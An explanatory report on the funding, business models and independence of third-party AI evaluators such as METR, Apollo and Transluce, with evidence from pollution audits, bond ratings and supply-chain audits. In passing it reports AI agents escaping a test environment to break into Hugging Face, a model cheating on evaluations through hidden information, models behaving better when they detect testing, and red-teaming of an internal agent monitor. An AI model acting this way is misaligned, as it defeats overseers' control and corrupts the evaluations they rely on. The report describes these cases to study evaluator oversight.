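# Funding and Business Models of Third-Party AI Evaluators

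## What do outside AI evaluators do, and what needs paying for?

Third-party AI evaluators are independent organizations that test an AI developer's models or safety practices. Developers are companies that build and deploy advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also run their own tests and publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its test results and risks. Outside evaluators add specialist knowledge, for instance of biology or hacking, and have no model to sell. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, put their number at a few dozen worldwide.

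Most third-party AI evaluators are nonprofits (CNBC, 2026). The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded in 2022. Apollo Research looks for signs that models work covertly against their developers, SecureBio tests what models know about biology, and Transluce studies model behavior more broadly. The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026. Late that month, NPR found no law requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it, and the pledge that six American technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary. Evaluators can therefore see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, regardless of who pays for the evaluation.

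### The kinds of work

The most familiar job is testing a model before release. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks and study what it does. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer system, and others look for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for this work to the launch of GPT-4, when outsiders tested early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development). For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

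Testing a model just before release misses some risks, however well funded the testing is. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs, and testing the finished model gives no information about those procedures. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

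Some evaluators therefore review the developer's reasoning as well as its model. A company writes a risk report explaining why it thinks the dangers of its models are under control, and the evaluator checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion. In May 2026 METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published the same month, was broader and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but it did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down.

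Outside evaluators also investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to work out how the agents had behaved, and METR took no payment, according to CNBC. Most of the evidence in such a case is in records that only the developer holds. A few weeks before its report on the hack, METR had published an outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings.

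Building benchmarks requires less from the developer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its maker can run it on any model on sale. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks for the work of particular industries. Benchmark makers can still work closely with developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes in *Support us* that it built its mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

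The newest kind of work is embedded evaluation, in which an outside evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly, as Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, looking for weaknesses. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to longer arrangements with several evaluators, on terms that vary considerably. Transluce, for example, stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks on site would not amount to "employee-like" access.

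According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. One imperfection that matters for funding is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while banks do not choose their examiners.

### What the work costs

Skilled staff are the scarcest resource for evaluators. Someone who can design a hard test for an advanced model can usually get a job building one, so evaluators compete for staff with companies that have far more money. Business Standard reported that METR had about 35 employees in 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.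 By 2026 she was saying that METR had raised substantial sums and still could not find enough researchers. METR went on to secure commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC.

Running the models also costs money. Developers meter use in tokens, small units of text, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses a great many of them. One run is seldom enough, because the same model may fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt. A theft at METR gives some idea of what this use is worth. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill in credits, METR (2026) disclosed that August.

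METR spent more on security afterwards, an expense that would be small for a university group writing about published models. An evaluator that handles a developer's secrets needs defenses good enough for the developer to trust, and it may also have to keep its own staff apart. METR's team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic, so METR cannot simply move its best-informed researcher from one project to the next.

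Some tests need expensive materials. To test whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, an evaluator needs to know of such flaws, which are sold on the exploit market. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, one evaluator told Axios, and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised the problem with an AI company, it suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

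The other large expense is human baselines, which measure how people perform on the same tasks. Without them, a model's score is hard to interpret. METR's best-known research tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Getting those times means paying skilled people to do the tasks while being timed. If a task takes an engineer two working days, each attempt costs two days of an engineer's pay, and one attempt is not enough for a good measurement. Costs rise as models improve, because only longer tasks are still difficult for them.

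Most evaluators have met these costs on small budgets, but the scale of funding may soon change. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation.

### Cash, in-kind support and access

Cash pays for salaries, security and baselines. In-kind support is help other than cash, mainly free model use and computing power. Access is the developer's permission to use unreleased models, read internal records and talk to the staff who made the decisions. Early access to a model counts partly as in-kind support, because it is valuable help, and partly as access, because it requires the developer's permission.

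It helps to separate cash, tokens and model access because they have different suppliers. A foundation can replace a developer's cash, and with a large enough grant it could also buy the tokens. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows unusually clearly that an evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any requests for more access during the six weeks.

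METR is in a similar position. It refuses money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens". In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has little reason to exaggerate this incentive.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most of the evaluators now working inside developers. METR's six people at Anthropic use the company's hardware and office space, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this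 as a conflict of interest.

It is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree. An evaluator is independent of a developer to the extent that it can displease the developer without losing anything it needs. In an interview with CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question a commercial evaluator faces after an unflattering report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit with no business to lose could still lose its tokens or its next invitation to evaluate a model. Personal ties also affect independence. METR has disclosed that some of the people on one evaluation had close relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid among people with the right expertise.

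### Five ways of paying

Evaluators get their funding in five main ways. Besides groups already mentioned, the table's examples include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Longview Philanthropy, which runs funds that pool money from several donors. The last column applies the definition of independence above.

| Arrangement | Source of the cash | Example | What a displeased developer could withhold |
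|---|---|---|---|
| Donations only | Foundations and individuals | METR, very nearly | Free tokens, access |
| Developer pays | The evaluated company, under contract | Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Fees, tokens, access |
| Investors plus product sales | Venture capital and customers | Vals AI, which announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 | Purchases, if the developer is a customer; access to unreleased models |
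| Government budget | Taxpayers | UK AI Security Institute | Access, where testing is voluntary |
| Pooled fund | Several payers, through a body that none of them controls alone | Longview Philanthropy's funds, which support METR | Access; contributions too, if developers pay in |

Few organizations fit a single category. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office and is also supported by the UK institute. Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations but also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google. Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates and also sells a product.

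An arrangement's presence in the table does not mean that the people using it think it is the right one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted how odd it was that Anthropic announced its payments to Accenture in the same post in which it said such money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic explained that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system.

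### What counts as an unfavorable finding

An unfavorable finding is a result that the evaluated developer would prefer not to see published, whether or not the result is serious. A developer may be happy to publish a score showing that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, because the score may impress customers even if it worries the public. A mediocre score on a benchmark of accounting tasks poses no danger, but the developer may want to keep it private because it could hurt sales. Findings about a model's conduct are the most likely to hurt the developer. For example, Business Standard reported that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information.

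An evaluator that spends a month with a developer and publishes nothing the developer dislikes may have been unwilling to criticize it for fear of losing fees or tokens, or may have lacked permission to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described three levels of access that Anthropic was developing, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio was at that level in October 2026 while it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If no criticism had appeared, outsiders could not have inferred whether SecureBio was willing to publish any.

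The evaluator may also have been unable to find problems. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release but got four, so it reduced the scope of its work. At least 20 business days are often necessary, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. OpenAI's limits on access during Apollo's four-month pilot may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the company's models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, a scientific problem that more time and better contracts would not solve.

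Outsiders can't tell these failures apart unless the evaluator describes its working conditions. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 answer a list of questions about those conditions and about their conflicts of interest. Transluce has promised to go further at OpenAI and report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

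## How can a payer influence findings it never edits?

A developer makes most of the decisions that shape an evaluation before anyone writes a report. It picks the evaluator, agrees on the questions and later decides whether to invite the same people back. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that financial and career ties can weaken an assessor's scrutiny even without fraud. An evaluator can avoid the pressure that comes from fees by refusing them, as METR does. Even an unpaid evaluator still faces pressure because the developer controls access to its models and staff and can offer jobs to evaluators.

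### Choosing the evaluator and the questions

The choice of evaluator matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three groups study the same model and, because their methods differ, one judges the risk low, one moderate and one high. A developer that knows their habits can hire the first. The resulting report will be sincere, and readers will never learn what the other two groups would have written. Refusing fees does nothing about this, since an unpaid evaluator also needs an invitation. The choice can extend to individuals. At OpenAI the company in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

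There is little sign so far that the leading developers have sought out lenient evaluators. For its first embedded assessments, announced on November 16, 2026, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticized the terms but called all four good picks. An obviously weak choice would be embarrassing while the field is small and closely watched. That deterrent will weaken if the field grows until outsiders can't keep track of which evaluators are strict.

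Narrowing an evaluation's scope, meaning the questions it covers and the evidence it may use, can avoid an unfavorable finding without requiring the evaluator to say anything false. In October 2026, METR proposed a broad method for assessing the worst plausible behavior of a developer's agents, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. When OpenAI announced METR's assessment the next month, a footnote described its scope as "less expansive" than the proposal. The scope was narrower even though METR covered its own costs.

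METR had faced similar limits before. Mother Jones reported that its investigators of the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report drew solely on the company's own document, and for that reason Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who see only the company's document can catch a weak argument but are unlikely to notice facts the company left out.

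The developer also influences whom the evaluators hear from. OpenAI will select the employees who speak to Apollo during its pilot. In autumn 2026 it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported, but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will get fewer leads, and readers will not be able to tell this from their reports.

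An evaluator that refuses fees gains some control over scope. A developer that pays by the day can limit the questions the evaluator studies by buying fewer days. An evaluator with its own money can assign more people or keep working on models that are already public.

### People who move between evaluators and developers

Individual evaluators can have a stake in a developer, most obviously through equity, even when their employer has none. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluation organizations are likely to recruit from AI companies, whose staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Someone who left a developer last year may therefore still profit when it does well. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), anyone with a financial interest in an organization does not work on Apollo's evaluations of it.

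Investment from a rival of the company being assessed can push findings the other way. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the voluntary standard AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the arrangement on that ground alone.

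The hope of a job is harder to police because it leaves no paperwork until someone makes an offer. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford argued that experts' incentives may shift as soon as they think they have a good chance of working for an AI company. By her figures, median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. She suspected that access tempts people even more than pay, because some questions about advanced AI are hard to study from outside.

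Refusing fees does not remove this influence, and can strengthen it if the evaluator then raises too little in donations to pay its staff well. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which must weaken the pull of developer jobs, although base salary excludes the equity that can make up much of a developer's offer.

AEF-1's disclosure rules can miss an evaluator's recent or prospective job with the developer. They include a question about whether anyone on the evaluation *simultaneously* works for the developer or a direct competitor, so a person who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that during the work for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one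 evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". His evidence for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. In another case he describes, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

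Bak-Coleman's earlier post traced many more such moves, including some through the charities that fund evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded the evaluator Guidelight. METR's internal policy includes a test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published the full details. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubted that the field as a whole would pass.

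Evaluators who leave to join a developer are a greater worry than those who come from one, though his critique treats the two much the same. A former employee who has sold their shares needs nothing more from the old employer and knows where to look for problems, and a field that barred such people would lose much of its expertise. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has to think about how a future boss will read the report. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it would address this directly, but it would make recruiting even harder.

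### What the next contract is worth

The pressure from fees is easiest to see in numbers. All the figures in the following example are invented. A developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and each year there is a 90% chance that it renews the contract. Let V stand for the fees, in millions, that the evaluator can expect after this year. With 90% probability it will receive another $2 million and then be exactly where it is today, with V still to come. Therefore

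V = 0.9 × (2 + V)

Subtracting 0.9V from both sides leaves 0.1V = 1.8, so V is $18 million. (The example ignores interest.)

Suppose a harsh report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 70%, and that if the contract is renewed, the chance of each later renewal returns to 90%. Expected future fees would fall from $18 million to 0.7 × (2 + 18), or $14 million, a loss equal to two years' fees. That prospect can influence the evaluator's findings even if the developer makes no threat and edits nothing, as long as the evaluator suspects that a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal.

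Apollo does not accept work whose pay depends on the outcome. This rule is sensible, and the arrangement in the example complies with it because this year's fee is fixed. But next year's fee does depend on the outcome, even though the contract doesn't link the two.

The size of the loss changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Expected future income before the report | After a harsh report | Loss |
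|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million a year; next renewal falls from 90% to 70% | $18.0 million | $14.0 million | $4.0 million |
| The same, but every later renewal stays at 70% too | $18.0 million | $4.7 million | $13.3 million |
| $2 million a year; next renewal falls from 50% to 30% | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $2 million plus $3 million of consulting; next renewal of both falls from 90% to 70% | $45.0 million | $35.0 million | $10.0 million |

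An evaluator has the most to lose from criticizing a client when their relationship is long and comfortable. If the contract was already insecure, it has little reason to hold back. This supports Koivula and Tlaie's proposal that assessors who work with a single AI company should rotate after a set period, since an assessor in the last year of a fixed term has no renewal to protect.

In the consulting row, the evaluation fee is the same as before, but the loss from a harsh report is two and a half times as large because the developer can cancel the consulting work too. Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company, and Accenture has its own commercial business with Anthropic. An evaluator that takes no money of any kind from developers avoids this financial pressure, while one that waives only its evaluation fee still faces most of it.

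Providing services to a developer can also compromise an evaluator, even without payment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire's assessment includes monitoring OpenAI's training runs and debugging undesired behavior, and that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but an assessor that helped repair a model is partly judging its own work when it reports on the result.

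The renewal calculation also applies to unpaid evaluators. The result is the same if the $2 million fee is replaced by early access and free tokens that the evaluator values at $2 million a year. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the forms of influence that AEF-1 can't address. Refusing fees does change the consequences of a dispute. METR could still pay its staff if OpenAI cut off its access, while an evaluator with two paying clients might have to lay people off if it lost one.

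### Softening the wording in advance

An evaluator that can foresee how a harsh report would hurt it may soften its findings in the first draft, perhaps without noticing. For example, it might write "the safeguards would benefit from further work" instead of "the safeguards failed under moderate effort". Both sentences (invented, like the numbers above) may be defensible. The developer then has no objection to the report, and their correspondence shows no interference because the developer never interfered.

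For this reason, a clean editing record is only partly reassuring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review of its risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's review of the text. This is good evidence about what happened to the draft, but it doesn't show what the draft would have contained if Anthropic had no say over METR's next project. In May, METR (2026) went further with its review of an earlier Anthropic report, publishing the original, an updated version and an account of the differences. Its main judgment was still blunt: Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

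Refusing fees weakens the motive to soften findings but doesn't remove it, because tokens, access, friendships and job prospects all remain. Before testing, evaluators can write down which results would count as a failure. This makes softening harder, because it is awkward to call a result encouraging after defining it as a failure.

### When candor is worth more than the contract

The example so far counts only the money an evaluator loses by being candid, but a reputation for candor can also attract clients. A developer that wants to convince investors or regulators gets little from an evaluator known to be generous. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) makes the best-known version of this argument, about accountants. An auditor tempted to please one client risks losing others if the truth comes out. DeAngelo treats that other business as a form of collateral, which grows with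 the size of the firm.

In the invented example, suppose the evaluator has 20 clients, each paying $2 million a year with a 90% chance of renewal. A harsh report on one of them still costs $4 million, but that is now a tenth of one year's revenue. If the evaluator softens the report and is exposed, and each of the other 19 clients becomes only 70% likely to renew next time, it loses 19 × $4 million, or $76 million. Softening therefore loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above about 5% (4 divided by 76). If the favored client also buys the $3 million of consulting, the threshold rises to about 13%. With only two clients and no consulting, softening is profitable on average unless exposure is certain.

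An evaluator that loses a client also loses less than the full fee, because it can put the same staff on other work. DeAngelo's argument rests on this smaller amount, the extra profit from keeping a particular client. Demand for experienced evaluators was high in 2026, so a well-known one could probably have replaced a lost contract, which reduced the financial risk of candor.

AI evaluation fits the rest of the theory less well. There are only a handful of leading developers, so no evaluator of the most advanced models can spread its income across 20 of them. The other clients are also developers, and they will punish a lenient evaluator only if they need outsiders to believe its reports. Otherwise, they might prefer a lenient one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the big AI companies for revenue would have an incentive to "start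 rubber-stamping stuff". The reputation argument therefore holds only if the reports are read by someone with power over the developer, such as an investor who can decline to buy shares or a regulator who can hold up a release.

Anthropic's recent conduct may be an example. It invited METR to assess how fast AI was speeding up its research as it prepared for its stock market debut, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also gave METR much deeper access in October, five months after METR published its criticism of the February risk report. The criticism did not end METR's work with Anthropic, although the order of events can't show that it led to the deeper access. The later assessment was also not a severe test of whether Anthropic accepts unwelcome findings. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice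 as fast as a year earlier, which alarms people worried about safety but might please prospective investors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to take the conclusions largely on trust, which is when an evaluator's reputation is most valuable to the developer. It would be much stronger evidence if a developer invited an evaluator back after a finding had delayed a release or driven away customers.

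An evaluator's reputation also depends on whether its errors are exposed, and some findings are far easier to check than others. Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun a test of its hacking ability and catch an evaluator that understated the result. Few outsiders can check a judgment about a developer's internal monitoring. If the danger is rare, an overly favorable judgment may go unchallenged for years because nothing has gone wrong yet.

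The number of competing evaluators matters too. Later theoretical work on auditing found that reputable firms stay honest partly because their reputation lets them charge more, and that this premium disappears if too many reputable firms compete for the same clients. Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into AI evaluation. The field badly needs the added capacity, but if enough respected evaluators compete for the same few developers, each will have less to gain from being candid.

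## What happened in other industries when the inspected company paid?

In many older industries the inspected company has paid its inspector for decades, and researchers have measured how this affects the inspector's reports. Most of these studies had to compare companies that differed in more than who paid. The strongest evidence comes from India, where economists changed the arrangement at a randomly chosen half of a group of factories and left the rest alone.

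### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, ordered a system of private pollution audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

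The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The paper estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

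To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The false readings were usually narrow passes. Nearly three-quarters of the reported particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably the range least likely to attract a regulator's attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors claimed. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to report a narrow pass than to document a very good result, so part of the problem was skimped work rather than favoritism.

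In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tried a different system at about half of the 473 plants in the study. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small margin. Engineering college staff re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

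Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The table shows what happened to the suspicious cluster of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| System | Auditors' readings in this range | Repeat readings in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The cluster shrank a great deal but did not disappear, so some auditors were probably still inventing numbers. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

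The reformed plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found their pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

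The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reports led to cleaner plants where the owners had reason to fear the regulator's response.

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms at once, so the experiment can't show which ones caused the results. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose among auditors paid from the central pool, they would look for a lenient one. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the larger fee and still make up numbers, or take money from the plant on the side. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would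 still skimp on the work.

Pay for accuracy may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomize the timing, and something else could have changed that year. There is no similar evidence for the central pool, so a reformer who copies only the pool is relying on a part that nobody tested by itself.

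The ordinary audit system already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, as Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI, and the reports were still false. Rotation removes a firm's hope of renewal at one plant, but a firm known to be lenient could always find another plant that wanted a lenient auditor.

### When bond-rating agencies changed who paid

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The two main American agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers (the bonds' issuers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to study the effect of the change.

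One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the study measured S&P's ratings against Moody's ratings of the same bonds, a general change in the bond market can't explain the rise.

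S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The increase reduced the interest an issuer paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. In the journal version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) reported that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or with lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain.

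This design shows that S&P became more generous after it started charging issuers, but it doesn't show that the new ratings were wrong, because S&P may have been too harsh before. Later research offers a more favorable explanation: issuers tell an agency more once they have a contract with it. That research found that, after the switch, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors. If that is right, some of the increase in ratings came from better information.

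A similar argument could support letting developers pay evaluators. A developer may be more open with a contractor that has signed its confidentiality terms than with a stranger, and the evaluator may learn things that make it less worried.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies. The agencies' better knowledge of these companies is less convincing as the full explanation, because the companies did not default less often. The benefit was also larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to put pressure on it.

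Some comparisons find no advantage in having investors pay. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. In this comparison, who paid was a poor guide to quality. A study of bond prices around some 2,000 rating changes also found little sign that conflicts of interest influenced the agencies much.

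These results don't refute the evidence from the 1970s. Qin and Zhou compared different companies, each with its own staff, methods and reputation, and any of those could hide the effect of the fee. Jiang and colleagues followed one agency through a change in who paid, so their result better measures the fee's effect, although it comes from a single event. It also suggests that the effect was modest, which would make it hard to detect among the other differences between companies.

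Having someone else pay can also change whom the agency wants to please. In the working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want to hold such bonds but must set aside more capital if the rating is low, so they too benefit from a generous rating. If an AI evaluator stopped charging developers, its new funders would need the same scrutiny, because they might want different findings than developers do.

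The amount of money at stake, as well as its source, seems to affect ratings. A research summary from the Review of Finance reports that credit rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever kind of debt earned them the most. In 2005, rating structured finance (securities built from pools of loans, such as mortgages) brought in 2.5 times as much as rating corporate bonds. By 2009, corporate bonds brought in more.

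### Familiarity, training and the choice of question

Many multinational companies send auditors into their suppliers' factories to check for problems such as child labor, blocked fire exits and faked payrolls. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, all carried out by one large firm at almost 6,000 suppliers. They compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

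When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Differences between the factories probably don't explain the gap, because buyers nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record.

The 8% difference is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One reason may be that buyers with brands to protect wanted to hear about problems and could move their orders elsewhere, whoever paid for the audit. In Gujarat, the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. The two studies also measured different things. Nobody reinspected the supplier factories, so the 8% is a difference between two kinds of audit, both of which may have missed many problems.

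Audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after accounting for who paid. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors grow friendly with managers and also tend to recheck what they noticed last time, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Along with Mählmann's results on rating agencies, this is the closest evidence from older industries on an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fee but returns to the same developers. It suggests that refusing fees leaves some bias, though perhaps not much. Returning also has advantages that a count of violations may not capture, such as knowing where the records are.

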